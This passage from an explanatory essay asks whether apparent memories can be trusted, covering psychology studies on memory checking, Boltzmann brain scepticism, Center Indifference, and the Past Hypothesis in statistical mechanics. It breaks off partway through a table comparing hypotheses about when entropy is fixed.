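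Other people's word can also mislead. Ten of the students had stopped believing a memory after someone pressured them not to discuss the event. Forty-six mentioned that someone they had asked could not confirm the memory, which is weak evidence if that person had simply forgotten. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* reports that contradiction by others changes people's belief in an event more easily than their recollection of it. Outside evidence seems to matter more when the memory is serious. According to *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse*, people who withdrew recovered memories of abuse often did so because of evidence such as media reports, as well as what others told them.

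### How people check a doubtful memory

In *A robust preference for cheap-and-easy strategies over reliable strategies*, Nash, Wade and colleagues asked students to imagine that someone had challenged one of their memories. Each of the 100 students in the first experiment's analysis listed five ways to find out whether a childhood event had happened, and five more for a recent event. Of their suggestions, 46 per cent involved asking other people, 12 per cent involved photographs or videos, and 20 per cent involved other physical evidence such as letters or scars.

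The students also rated how reliable each method was, how much effort or money it would take, and how likely they were to use it. The effort or money required predicted their choices about twice as strongly as reliability did. They preferred easier or cheaper methods for important memories as well as trivial ones, and even when they imagined checking a memory for a police statement. These choices were hypothetical, and people might take more trouble in a real case.

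In *Preference for cheap and easy memory verification strategies*, 535 people imagined that they had seen an accident and that friends had then made them question what they remembered. Those who distrusted their memories most had the strongest preference for checking methods that took little effort, although one might expect them to check more carefully.

The easiest way for the woman to check her memory is probably to call her mother. But if the memory came from one of her mother's stories, her mother's agreement would add no evidence. Her mother is also likely to reject whatever doesn't match the family's version of events. The memories she keeps will then agree with one another and with the family's version, but partly because the family helped select them. Nash and colleagues note that people sometimes abandon genuine memories because they trust a fallible source, and sometimes keep false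 ones despite contrary evidence.

People seldom check a memory unless something has cast doubt on it. If they investigate only the memories that conflict with their main story, they will find mistakes only among those, and won't learn how many of the memories that fit it are also wrong.

### Forgetting leaves no count

A person can stop believing a memory and still count it as one that failed to fit, but not if she has forgotten it. If Conway was right that people find it hard to recall what doesn't suit their life stories, they will lose more conflicting memories than fitting ones, which would bias the evidence. If they forgot both kinds at the same rate, the woman would have fewer memories to go on, but the evidence would not be biased.

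Suppose she forgets half of her conflicting memories and none of the fitting ones. If her past is real, 90 of every 100 original memories fit and 5 of the 10 conflicting ones survive, so a surviving memory fits with probability 90/95. If her memories are noise, 50 fit and 25 of the 50 conflicting ones survive, so the probability is 50/75. Each fitting memory now favours a real past by a factor of 1.42 instead of 1.8. The table shows the effect on the evidence if she has seven memories left and they all fit.

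| Share of conflicting memories forgotten | Seven agreeing memories favour a real past by |
|---|---|
| None | 61 to 1 |
| Half | 12 to 1 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.8 to 1 |
| All | 1 to 1 |

She has the same seven memories in every row, and they agree equally well. She can't tell from them which row applies to her.

An old diary that she has not reread might help. She could sort its entries into those that fit her present idea of that year and those that conflict with it, then check what share of each she remembers. If she remembers 40 per cent of the entries that fit and 20 per cent of those that conflict, she has kept conflicting memories at half the rate of the others, which corresponds to the second row. To apply this to all her memories, she would have to assume that she loses false memories at the same rates as true ones, because she cannot learn from a diary which false memories she used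 to have.

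## Coherent memories as evidence against a random origin

A brain that formed by chance a moment ago has had no time to forget anything or to reject conflicting memories, so if its apparent memories agree, that is luck. The woman from the bakery has thousands of memories that mostly fit together, so a random origin looks like a very poor explanation of them. But on some theories, the universe will last long enough for brains with such coherent memories to form by chance many times.

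### The argument from cosmology

Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, describes how lone brains, called Boltzmann brains, would form by chance. Long after the stars have burned out, random motion will still, very rarely, bring particles together in an orderly arrangement. Small arrangements are far more likely than large ones, so lone brains should form much more often than planets with people on them. If the universe lasts long enough, these brains will outnumber all the creatures that ever evolved, and many will exactly match a particular person's brain, including its apparent memories. Some leading cosmological models predict this, arguably including the one that best fits current data, although Pittard adds that cosmology is far from settled. Norton (2022), in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*, objects that the hypothesis lacks the physical foundation of Ludwig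 Boltzmann's nineteenth-century arguments, which it extends.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, divide the sceptical argument into two steps:

1. Ordinary scientific reasoning could lead us to accept a cosmology in which Boltzmann brains with exactly your experiences far outnumber ordinary observers with those experiences.
2. You cannot tell which of these observers you are, so you should divide your confidence equally among them and conclude that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

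In Pittard's example, the history of the universe contains 1,000 observers with your experiences, and 999 of them are Boltzmann brains. If you divide your credence equally among these observers, your probability of being a Boltzmann brain is 0.999. The argument assumes that a brain physically identical to yours would have the same experiences, even alone in empty space.

Russell needed only the possibility of a population with false memories. Here a respectable physical theory predicts that the deceived observers will exist.

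### What chance would make her remember

Dogramaci and Schoenfield reply with Bayes's theorem. They compare how probable the woman's present experiences, including her apparent memories, would be if she were a Boltzmann brain and if she were an ordinary observer. Both probabilities are tiny because the experiences are so detailed, and even an ordinary observer might have lived any of a vast number of lives. But an ordinary observer's experiences must be coherent enough to represent surroundings she could really be in. A Boltzmann brain has no such restriction, so it could have any experience an ordinary observer could have, as well as what Dogramaci and Schoenfield call an "unimaginably nightmarish jumble of incoherent sensations". Because the probability is spread over more possible experiences, the woman's are less probable if she is a Boltzmann brain.

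Suppose, for example, that there are a million possible sets of apparent memories, and only 1,000 of them are coherent. An ordinary observer is equally likely to have any of the 1,000, and a Boltzmann brain is equally likely to have any of the million. The woman's coherent set then has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if she is an ordinary observer and 1 in 1,000,000 if she is a Boltzmann brain. The likelihood ratio is 1/1,000, so if the odds that she was a Boltzmann brain started at 1 to 100, they are now 1 to 100,000.

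Dogramaci and Schoenfield suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds of someone being a Boltzmann brain rather than an ordinary observer are 1 to 100, though they think the true odds are far lower. Her experiences would make her more likely to be a Boltzmann brain than an ordinary observer only if a Boltzmann brain were more than 100 times as likely to have them. Dogramaci and Schoenfield find no reason to think a Boltzmann brain is any more likely to have them.

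In the example, the ratio is the share of random brains whose memories are coherent, and nobody knows that share. Saad points out in *Lessons from the Void* that the share depends on how many of the possible experiences are disorderly, and on whether chance fluctuations, or the laws that connect brains with experiences, favour orderly ones. If one random brain in ten had coherent memories, the woman's memories would count against a random origin by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000. If all random brains did, the factor would be 1 and her memories would not be evidence either way.

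The reply assumes that scepticism was improbable before she learned any cosmology, as Dogramaci and Schoenfield acknowledge. They aim to show that evidence for Boltzmann brains creates no new reason for doubt, and they leave the old reasons to other arguments. If she had started with odds of a million to one in favour of being a Boltzmann brain, the same memories would reduce those odds to 1,000 to 1. The memories' coherence would count against a random origin, but she should still believe she had one.

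They also consider the view that evidence consists of what experience presents, such as "here is an apple" or "it is raining now". Most Boltzmann brains have only empty space around them, so this evidence favours ordinary observers even more strongly. But it supports trusting perception more than trusting memory, because the corresponding evidence from memory would be "I worked in a bakery", which she cannot take for granted while asking whether her memories are true.

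### The brains that share her memories exactly

The obvious objection is that the problem comes from the coherent Boltzmann brains. Suppose there are a million possible sets of memories, 1,000 of them coherent. The universe contains one ordinary observer for each coherent set, and 999 million Boltzmann brains spread evenly over all the sets. Only one Boltzmann brain in a thousand is coherent, but 999 Boltzmann brains have exactly the woman's memories, and only one ordinary observer does. These 1,000 observers all find their memories equally coherent, so coherence cannot help her tell which of them she is.

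Her memories do make it more probable that she is a Boltzmann brain with exactly those memories, just as they made it more probable that a designer had supplied them. Dogramaci and Schoenfield reply that this does not support scepticism in general. If someone seems to see a cup of coffee, it becomes more probable that she is hallucinating coffee, but not that she is hallucinating at all.

With the earlier figures, the probability that she is a Boltzmann brain with exactly these memories rises from about 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000, while the probability that she is a Boltzmann brain of any kind falls from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The two end up equal because, once she knows which memories she has, the only way she could be a Boltzmann brain is to be one with these memories.

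The arithmetic is right, but the sceptic can accept it and still object by starting from different odds. If the woman regards herself as equally likely to be any observer in the crowded universe, her odds of being a Boltzmann brain start at 999 million to 1,000, or 999,000 to 1. Her coherent memories reduce them by the same factor of 1,000, which leaves 999 to 1. The two sides agree on how strongly coherence counts against a random origin, but disagree about whether the number of Boltzmann brains should set the starting odds.

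### "I remember this" and "someone remembers this"

The evidence is that the woman has these memories, not merely that somebody does. In a universe with 999 million random brains, some random brain will almost certainly have her exact memories, but the probability that any given random brain has them is still one in a million.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield credit Pittard with an example that shows why the difference matters. An urn holds three marbles, each red or blue, with at least one of each colour. Many people have already drawn a marble and put it back, and you know that at least one of them saw red and at least one saw blue. You think it equally likely that most of the marbles are red and that most are blue. Then you draw a red marble. A red draw has a probability of 2/3 if most are red and 1/3 if most are blue, so the probability that most are red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. You already knew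 that someone had seen a red marble, so the change comes from learning that you drew one yourself.

The same confusion can make cosmology seem more threatening than it is. Suppose some evidence makes it more probable that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains, and a universe full of them makes it more probable that you are one. The evidence still need not make it more probable that you are one. Dogramaci and Schoenfield illustrate this with a roulette wheel. Learning that it landed on 1 or 2 makes "2 or 3" more probable, and learning "2 or 3" makes "3 or 4" more probable, but "1 or 2" rules out "3 or 4". In an earlier article, Dogramaci argued that a person can't infer "I am probably a Boltzmann brain" from "most observers like me are Boltzmann brains", because she has to consider her total evidence, and she always knows more about herself than that she belongs to the group.

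A defender of the second step can reply that the woman's duplicates share all her evidence. Each of them also seems to know whatever else she knows about herself.

### Center Indifference

This reply relies on a principle called Center Indifference. Philosophers call a particular person at a particular time in a particular possible world a "center". The principle is that you should give equal credence to any two centers in the same world that both fit your evidence. Builes defends a precise version of it in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, and Pittard gives one of the main reasons for it. When two theories fit the data, we normally choose the simpler one. But "I am the ordinary observer" and "I am the 512th Boltzmann brain" describe exactly the same universe, so neither is a simpler theory of it, and favouring one seems arbitrary.

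Dogramaci and Schoenfield tried to show that the principle has absurd results. Let H be the hypothesis that at least 99 per cent of the brains with the woman's evidence are Boltzmann brains. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Given her evidence, Center Indifference makes her more likely to be a Boltzmann brain if H is true than if H is false.
2. Support of this kind works in both directions, so, given her evidence, H is more probable if she is a Boltzmann brain than if she is an ordinary observer.
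3. If she is a Boltzmann brain, her evidence is random and has no bearing on what the universe is like. H was improbable to begin with, so its probability stays below one half.
4. So H has a probability below one half even if she is an ordinary observer.

The conclusion would hold no matter what evidence she had. An ordinary observer with perfect instruments could sample brains from all over the universe, find that every one was a Boltzmann brain, and still not be entitled to think H more likely than not.

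Pittard agrees that this would be absurd, but he rejects the third step. H concerns only brains with this particular evidence, and some evidence belongs mostly to Boltzmann brains even where they are rare. For example, an ordinary observer with a reliable memory would almost never remember tossing 100 fair coins and getting 100 tails, because that result almost never happens. A Boltzmann brain's memory does not depend on any tosses, so suppose that one that seems to remember tossing 100 coins is equally likely to remember any number of tails from 0 to 100. Suppose also that Boltzmann brains make up only a tenth of all coherent brains. Among brains that seem to remember 100 tails, they will then outnumber ordinary observers by more than 10²⁷ to 1.

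Surveys of brains work in the same way. Pittard imagines a machine that tests 1,000 randomly chosen coherent brains and displays how many are Boltzmann brains. If ordinary observers are 1,000 times as common as Boltzmann brains, they will see "1,000" on the display less than once in 10³⁰⁰⁰ surveys. But a Boltzmann brain that hallucinates a reading might be as likely to hallucinate "1,000" as any other number. So if she is a Boltzmann brain and seems to see "1,000", H is probably true. The third step therefore fails for exactly the kind of evidence that was supposed to make the conclusion absurd.

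He adds that the original argument would prove too much. His example is a person drawn at random from a huge simulated world in which some inhabitants have reliable beliefs and others have random ones. The same four steps would show that a reliable inhabitant's beliefs could never make it probable that most inhabitants with those beliefs were unreliable. Nobody in this example is wondering who they are, so Center Indifference cannot be the source of the problem.

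Dogramaci and Schoenfield have since accepted the criticism. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) concede in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* that the earlier arguments give no new reason to reject Center Indifference. The remaining reason is the old one, that the principle leads to scepticism if the science turns out a certain way.

They add that Center Indifference also makes scepticism harder to answer. Some philosophers hold that a person may trust herself because otherwise she could not inquire into anything. That might entitle the woman to assume that she is not deceived, but it gives her no reason to think that other people aren't. Under Center Indifference she needs both assumptions, since she can be confident about herself only if she is confident about most of the observers she might be. If engineers seemed about to mass-produce brains in vats, she would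 have to bet that they would fail.

### The price of favouring yourself

Dogramaci and colleagues examine an alternative called Center Bias, on which you give less credence to being a deceived observer than to being an undeceived one in the same world. They represent the bias by a discount factor, so a factor of 0.1 means that each deceived observer counts for a tenth of an undeceived one. Even with that discount, 999 duplicates leave odds of about 100 to 1 (999 × 0.1) that the woman is a Boltzmann brain. To bring the odds down to 1 to 100, the factor would have to be about one in 100,000.

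Center Bias also conflicts with ordinary reasoning about chance. Suppose one undeceived person exists on Monday and dies that night, and then a fair coin lands. If it lands tails, another undeceived person exists on Tuesday. If it lands heads, the person on Tuesday is deceived about the colour of her room. Someone who knows that it is Monday should surely think heads and tails equally likely, so the Monday person must have the same weight in both cases, say 1. Tuesday's person then adds 1 to tails but, with a factor of 0.1 for deception, only 0.1 to heads. The probability of heads before considering any evidence is therefore 1.1/3.1, or about 0.35, although the coin is fair.

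Dogramaci and colleagues note that similar puzzles arise in other problems about who and when you are, so this does not refute Center Bias. But it does mean a person cannot count herself as special and leave the rest of her reasoning unchanged. Both principles also face a difficulty if the universe contains infinitely many observers of each kind, because "most of them" then has no clear meaning. Dogramaci and colleagues set that case aside.

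### Can anyone believe that she is a Boltzmann brain?

The physicist Sean Carroll accepts that a universe full of Boltzmann brains would be a problem. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, he argues that choosing a convenient probability distribution over observers does not solve it. He faults the theories that predict such a universe, because he thinks they are cognitively unstable. Suppose the woman reads about cosmology, accepts that Boltzmann brains are everywhere, and concludes that she is one. Her memories of reading about cosmology are then random, so she has lost her reason for the conclusion. If she decides that she is an ordinary observer after all, she can trust those memories again, and they lead her back to the conclusion that she is a Boltzmann brain. Carroll would break this circle by giving any such cosmology a prior probability so low that no evidence could make it credible.

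Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that there is no circle to break. He compares a simpler case in which you swallow a pill that you think is aspirin and then read the label on the bottle. It describes a drug called Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the text on pill bottles. If you trust your eyes, you have taken a drug that makes them untrustworthy, but if you don't, you seem to have no reason to think that you took it.

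The puzzle disappears once you ask how likely you were to see those words on each hypothesis. Elga works through three versions:

- You were certain that the bottle was correctly labelled and that only Labelscramble could disturb your vision. You could then see those words only if you had taken the drug, so you should be sure that you took it. You can be sure of this without trusting your eyes.
- You gave a little credence to many odd possibilities, such as a mislabelled bottle, some other drug or an eye disease, and each was about equally likely to make you see those words. You should now be confident that something odd is happening, but not that it is any particular thing. With 20 such possibilities, each ends up at about 5 per cent.
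- You know that mislabelled bottles always carry the name of a real drug, while Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, which are nearly always gibberish. A readable label is now strong evidence that something is odd, and almost decisive evidence that you did not take Labelscramble.

A Boltzmann brain is like the drug in the last version, because it could experience almost anything and would nearly always experience gibberish. Elga credits this point to Dogramaci and Schoenfield and to the physicist Don Page, who made it in 2024. Even someone who accepts Center Indifference can use this point.

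Suppose the woman starts with even odds between a small universe, containing only ordinary observers, and the crowded one described above. An observer picked at random from the small universe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having her memories. In the crowded universe, only 1,000 of roughly 999 million observers have them, or about one in a million. Her memories therefore favour the small universe, where she cannot be a Boltzmann brain, by about 1,000 to 1. She should conclude that the universe does not contain so many Boltzmann brains, rather than that she is one. Page suggested the same conclusion.

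This way of counting treats her as a random sample from all the observers in a universe, and Elga acknowledges that the right rule is disputed. Another difficulty is that the woman would be rejecting a cosmological theory because her memories make sense, even if telescope observations seemed to support it. But if the astronomical evidence were more than 1,000 times as likely in the crowded universe, it would outweigh the coherence of her memories.

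Elga argues that as the evidence against a small universe grows, so does the chance that something else explains it. The woman might be the victim of an elaborate conspiracy, or insane, or a brain in a vat. Each possibility was improbable at first, but could make her present experiences far more likely than a random origin could. As with the pill, she might end up confident that something was badly wrong while giving little credence to any particular explanation, including that she is a Boltzmann brain.

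Elga thinks that if a random origin really were the only serious rival left, the woman could stably believe in it. Her reason would be that experiences like hers were more likely to arise by chance than in any other way, and this reason would not depend on trusting her memories of what cosmologists had written. Elga considers this case very implausible. His argument answers Carroll's charge of instability, but it also removes an easy objection to the random-origin hypothesis. The woman can no longer reject it on the ground that nobody could coherently accept it, so she has to reject it as improbable.

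### Being misled about the science

Pittard takes up Elga's possibility and makes it the main threat. He thinks philosophers have made things too easy for themselves by asking only whether a person should believe that she is a Boltzmann brain. Suppose the woman has clear memories of learning that cosmologists agree on well-supported models full of Boltzmann brains. He says that one of three things must be true:

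| Possibility | Cost of believing it |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann brains do outnumber ordinary observers with her experiences | By Center Indifference, she is probably one, and her memories are worthless |
| Cosmologists agree on this, but they are wrong | She rejects a well-supported scientific prediction |
| Cosmologists never agreed on this, and her memories of it are misleading | She may be dreaming, deceived or ill, and other memories are in doubt |

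Only the second possibility lets her keep her ordinary view of the world. If the evidence were moderate, she could easily choose it, since scientists are sometimes wrong. But if the evidence seemed as strong as the evidence that there is more than one galaxy, it might be more likely that she had somehow been misled about what scientists thought than that the whole profession was wrong.

Pittard uses a thought experiment to show that strange evidence can overcome a reasonable confidence in one's senses. He imagines collecting 100 coins from various places, tossing each once in an empty wood, and seeing every one land tails. The probability that 100 fair coins all land the same way is 1 in 2⁹⁹. The prior probability that he was having an extremely realistic dream was surely higher than that.

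A low prior for scepticism does not by itself prevent this. Suppose the woman thought there was a one in a million chance that she would have such memories because of some deception, and a one in ten million chance that she would have them because cosmologists had made an enormous mistake. Once she has the memories, deception is ten times as probable as the mistake, leaving aside the possibility that the cosmologists are right. Pittard makes this point against the philosopher David Wallace, who argued that a low prior for sceptical scenarios keeps them improbable after the evidence is in.

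Pittard grants that the present evidence for Boltzmann brains is too weak to put anyone in this position. The problem would also not arise if, for instance, a lone brain in space would not be conscious. And how much of her past the woman would have reason to doubt depends on how she had been misled. If someone had forged every article she read about cosmology, she would have reason to doubt much that she had learned from print, but hardly the summer at the bakery. If she had been dreaming all her life, she would have reason to doubt that summer too.

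If Pittard is right, however, ruling out chance does not by itself restore her confidence in memory, because the argument from random experience does not apply to deceivers or realistic dreams.

### Predicting the next moment

The woman cannot settle the matter by counting to ten and seeing whether she is still there, even though most Boltzmann brains fall apart almost at once. When she reaches ten, her only evidence that she started at one is her memory, and a brain that had just formed could have that memory too.

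The future matters in a different way in *Algorithmic Idealism*, a theory developed by the physicist Markus Müller. He and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who disagrees with him, set out their dispute in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), which they call an adversarial collaboration. McQueen believes that observers live in a physical world. Müller holds that what fundamentally exists is a "self state", a pattern containing everything there is to a person at a moment, including memories. The same pattern may occur in an ordinary brain and in countless Boltzmann brains, but he thinks you are the pattern, not any of the brains. So on his view, asking which brain you are is like asking whether the number five is the fingers of your left hand or your right.

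You can instead ask what you will experience next. In Müller's theory, the probability of a next state depends on how simply a computer program could produce it as a continuation of the pattern so far. In his preliminary model, a self state is a string of 0s and 1s that grows as you learn more. After a long run of 1s, another 1 is more probable than a 0, because a very short program can produce the unbroken run. The woman's memories describe an orderly world with stable laws, so another ordinary moment continues them far more simply than a sudden burst of radiation in empty space. She should therefore expect the ordinary moment, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

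McQueen objects that a self state is supposed to include more than a person is aware of. Müller's own example is an insect near the edge of a table, whose nervous system might contain signs of the edge that the insect doesn't notice. A Boltzmann brain might likewise contain signs of the chaos around it, which would make disintegration the natural continuation. Müller replies that nearly all Boltzmann brains are uncorrelated with their surroundings, because the brain and its surroundings both arise by chance, so such a brain contains no information that could be used to predict what comes next. McQueen also asks what the probabilities are probabilities of, if no lasting self moves from one state to the next. Müller agrees that this needs more work, and the two leave readers to decide whether he has met the objections.

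Even if he has, the theory offers little help with the past. It gives the woman a reason to expect her orderly experiences to continue, but she wants to know whether the ones she remembers occurred. The preliminary model gives each self state exactly one possible predecessor, so in that sense she has a definite past. But the model gets this result by assuming that nobody forgets anything, so it cannot be used to test whether memory is trustworthy. McQueen and Müller describe this assumption as a simplification.

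### Larger accidents

Saad offers a way to protect physics from Boltzmann brains by denying that they are conscious. On one theory with this result, a person experiences a blue triangle only if her brain state is of a kind that varies with the presence of blue triangles under suitable conditions. A lone brain in the void has no such connection with anything. If Boltzmann brains are not conscious, the woman can rule out being one because she is conscious, without appealing to the coherence of her memories.

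But chance could also produce larger regions, called Boltzmann bubbles. A bubble might contain a body, a room, a town or a whole planet. Its inhabitants could see and handle real things, so it is harder to deny that they are conscious. Larger bubbles are rarer than smaller ones, but Saad notes that theories on which Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers generally predict that bubble inhabitants do too. Many of their everyday beliefs would be true, but their beliefs about distant stars would be false. Saad tries to deal with bubbles through a more radical theory, on which what anyone experiences depends on the state of the entire universe.

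Saad discusses beliefs in general, but for memory it matters when the bubble formed, because that determines how much of a person's remembered life is real. If a bubble the size of a town formed this morning, the woman sees the street correctly but never worked in the bakery she remembers. If it formed the year after the summer she remembers working there, her memories of that summer are false, but her memories of everything since the bubble formed are true. If it formed a century before her birth, she lived through everything she remembers, and the real-past hypothesis is true of her even though her town began by accident.

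Dogramaci and Schoenfield's reply does not cover all of these cases. They count a person as ordinary if she is not massively deceived about her nearby surroundings, and they say they are not defending any view about the origin of our galaxy. The woman in this morning's town may therefore count as ordinary even if she is wrong about her whole life.

Coherent memories can still be evidence against some bubbles. If a bubble formed the year after she left the bakery, chance produced her memories of that summer, while ordinary experience produced the later ones. She should then expect the earlier memories to be a jumble and the later ones to make sense. If both are equally coherent, and the earlier ones explain things she has since found, such as a scar from an oven door, she has evidence against a bubble of that age. As before, she could still be in one of the rare bubbles where the earlier memories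 happen to be coherent.

In *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, Dogramaci (2026) grants a person more knowledge of the recent past. He allows her evidence to include facts about her surroundings and lets her keep justified beliefs from one moment to the next, so she can be sure that she did not pop into existence seconds ago. He makes these assumptions to show how little they help with the more distant past. He argues that someone can be entitled to believe she has been in this room for more than five minutes and still have no principled reason to believe that dinosaurs existed, unless she can justify an assumption about how orderly the universe was at its beginning.

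## Whether physics can vouch for memory

Dogramaci's doubt about dinosaurs comes from a problem in physics that is older than the idea of Boltzmann brains. The usual statistical argument that the world will be more disordered tomorrow also implies that it was more disordered yesterday. If that were right, the woman's memories of the bakery, and any payslips that confirm them, would be more likely to be products of chance than traces of a summer job.

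### Entropy forwards and backwards

Physicists measure disorder by entropy, which depends on how many microscopic arrangements would look the same to us. For example, if a box has two chambers joined by a small hole and contains ten molecules, there is only one way for all ten to be in the left chamber. There are 45 ways for two of them to be in the right chamber, and 252 ways for five of them to be there. The entropy of each state is the logarithm of the number of ways it can occur, so an even split has the highest entropy.

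Suppose each molecule has a one in ten chance of changing chambers in any minute, and two are now in the right chamber. After ten minutes, the expected number there is about 4.7. The molecules drift towards an even split because many more arrangements are nearly even, not because anything pushes them that way. With realistic numbers, exceptions almost never happen. Norton considers an ordinary volume of gas with 10²⁴ molecules, where the chance of finding them all in the left half is one half to the power of 10²⁴.

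Almost every proposed set of basic laws since Newton is time-symmetric, which means that any sequence of events the laws allow could also happen in reverse. So if we know only that two molecules are on the right now, the same calculation gives the same answer, 4.7, for the box ten minutes ago. The gas was probably more evenly spread then, and some of it later gathered on the left by chance.

Norton points out that if we suppose the gas started out even more concentrated, we replace one improbable state with a more improbable one. If twenty molecules move about at random, they will all be in one particular half of the box about one time in a million, and all in one particular quarter about one time in a trillion.

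Physicists call this the reversibility problem and usually credit it to Josef Loschmidt, a contemporary of Boltzmann's. It applies to anything that is not yet fully disordered. By this reasoning, a half-melted block of ice in a warm room was probably more melted ten minutes ago. Dogramaci points out that it would also mean there was never an ice age and the fossils in museums did not come from living animals. The woman's payslips and memories are also present arrangements of matter, so the same reasoning makes them more likely to be fluctuations than traces of her past.

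### How a footprint records a walk

Nobody believes this about ice, and people read records successfully all the time. To see what they are relying on, take an example from *Present Records of the Past Hypothesis*, in which someone finds a footprint on a beach and infers that a person walked there. The inference involves three times:

1. At first the sand was smooth.
2. Then somebody walked across it.
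3. Now there is a footprint.

A footprint is evidence that someone walked across the sand between two times only if the sand was smooth at the first. The philosopher of physics David Albert calls the smooth sand a "ready state". He wrote in 2000 that inference from a record goes "from two times to a third which lies in between them", rather than from one time to another. Similarly, exposed photographic film shows what was in front of the camera only if the film was blank beforehand.

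The woman's memory of the name Colin also depends on a ready state. It records a meeting with the bakery manager only if, before that summer, her brain was in a condition that would not have produced the memory without the meeting. If her brother had already told her the manager's name, she could remember it without having met the manager.

Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, explain why ready states lie in the past. The tide smooths a beach whatever marks were on it, so beaches with different marks end up in the same condition. But time-symmetric laws do not let different microscopic states merge into one, so the differences must go elsewhere, mostly into the surroundings as heat, which raises total entropy. Since total entropy rises towards the future, the smoothing has to come before the footprint. The beach itself need not have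 had lower entropy when it was smooth.

If you know which program a computer is running and what one part of its memory contains, you may be able to work out what another part contained earlier or will contain later. Wolpert and Kipper argue that human memory is instead like film and footprints, which give information only about the past. But nobody has traced in detail how the growth of entropy would make the brain's memories valid. In a later paper, Wolpert and other colleagues write, "We just believe that this must be the case."

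### A ready state for the whole universe

Someone who reads the footprint also needs a reason to think the sand was smooth beforehand. A Polaroid photograph taken that morning would help, but only if the paper was blank before it went into the camera. A record of the blank paper would need a still earlier ready state, and so on. Albert ends the regress at the beginning of the universe, whose initial condition he calls the "mother of all ready states".

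He gave the name "Past Hypothesis" to the assumption that this condition had very low entropy. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) traces the idea to Boltzmann in 1896, although Boltzmann seems to have preferred the view that our part of the universe is a huge fluctuation. Richard Feynman also argued in the 1960s that physicists must add such an assumption to their laws.

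The low-entropy state has to come at the very beginning, so that no time precedes it. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) explains that if you assume low entropy at any later moment, the reversibility problem returns, because entropy would probably have been higher before that moment.

Knowing how a system started changes what we should infer about its past. If two of the ten molecules are now on the right, we would expect 2.6 to have been there a minute ago. If we learn that all ten were on the left two minutes ago, the figure falls to 1.1, so the gas has probably been spreading out since then. Similarly, if the universe began with very low entropy, the ice was probably less melted ten minutes ago, and the footprint was probably made by a foot.

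There can be no record, in Albert's sense, of the initial state, because such a record would need an even earlier ready state. People also read footprints long before anyone thought of the Past Hypothesis. Albert replies that natural selection and experience have given living things a rough, mostly unconscious familiarity with the hypothesis's consequences. A bee, for example, can treat a scent as a sign of a flower without knowing any cosmology. If the Past Hypothesis is true, this account explains why creatures that trust records do well. The account cannot show that the hypothesis is true, because biologists learned about natural selection from fossils and other records.

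Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer also argue that a low-entropy beginning leaves the present with few probable pasts but many possible futures, and that this is why we have records only of the past. *Present Records of the Past Hypothesis* objects that Albert and Loewer can make sense of the narrow range of pasts only by appealing to present records, which they were trying to explain. Wolpert and Kipper object that many things we know about do not gain entropy. We know far more about the weather five weeks ago than five weeks from now, although the weather has not become more disordered since.

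### Trusting records in order to trust records

Cosmologists' evidence that the universe began with low entropy consists of telescope data, published papers and their own memories. All of these are records, and on Albert's account records are trustworthy because the universe began with low entropy. This reasoning is circular, like arguments for the reliability of memory.

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, argue that the sceptic's reasoning undermines itself. A sceptic who says that our memories are probably fluctuations relies on the laws of physics. Those laws connect events at different times, so physicists needed records of how past experiments began in order to discover them. If those records are fluctuations too, they are unreliable, and the sceptic no longer has a reason to believe the laws.

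Rovelli and Wolpert compare the sceptic to a prosecutor who shows only one of two security videos. The first shows Bob in John's house at the time of the murder, and his fingerprints are on the gun. The second shows a robber taking the gun from Bob's coat and shooting John. The sceptic likewise keeps the laws and leaves out the records that supported them.

This objection works only if the fluctuation happened recently. Rovelli and Wolpert describe a version in which the universe reached its low point of entropy 500 years ago. In that version entropy has risen ever since, so laboratory notebooks, photographs and the woman's memories of the bakery can all be reliable. The records from which physicists learned the laws are reliable too, so the hypothesis does not undermine itself. But apparent evidence of earlier times, such as a Roman coin, would be misleading, because the coin would never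 have belonged to a Roman.

If you move the low point in entropy back another 13 billion years or so, this hypothesis becomes the Past Hypothesis. Rovelli and Wolpert think cosmological data support the earlier date, but they also say that no data could confirm or refute the 500-year version. These claims are hard to combine, because if a fluctuation 500 years ago would have left the sky looking exactly as it does, astronomers' observations are equally probable on both hypotheses and cannot favour either. The preference for the earlier date therefore needs another justification, and Rovelli and Wolpert appeal to coherence. They accept that the circularity is unavoidable, but consider it harmless as long as the resulting picture of the world is coherent and makes good predictions.

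### Choosing which dates to hold fixed

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, put these arguments into mathematical form. They treat the universe's entropy as a quantity that changes partly at random, and begin with what they call the entropy conjecture. It has three parts:

- The rule for how entropy changes is the same at all times.
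- The rule is the same forwards and backwards.
- If you fix a low value of entropy at one moment and nothing else, the expected entropy is higher at later moments.

They call any process with the first two features a Boltzmann process. The second feature means that, for any two values a and b and any length of time k,

P(a at time t + k, given b at time t) = P(a at time t − k, given b at time t)

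Together with the third part, this makes the expected entropy higher at earlier moments too. The process is also Markovian, meaning that once you know the entropy at one moment, knowing earlier values doesn't help you predict later ones.

The entropy conjecture does not specify the moments at which we should fix the entropy. Wolpert and colleagues say that Boltzmann did not settle this and that physics alone cannot. They call the values someone chooses to fix the "nailed" set, and use it to define the rival hypotheses. The Boltzmann brain hypothesis, in their sense, is that the entropy conjecture is true, that the only nailed value is the universe's entropy now, and that this value is far below the long-run average. The Past Hypothesis is the same, except that the nailed value is the entropy at the Big Bang or shortly after it.

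| Hypothesis | Date at which entropy is fixed | What it implies for records |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann brain | Now | Entropy was higher in the past, so records are probably fluctuations |
| 500-year version | 500 years ago | Records made since then can be reliable |
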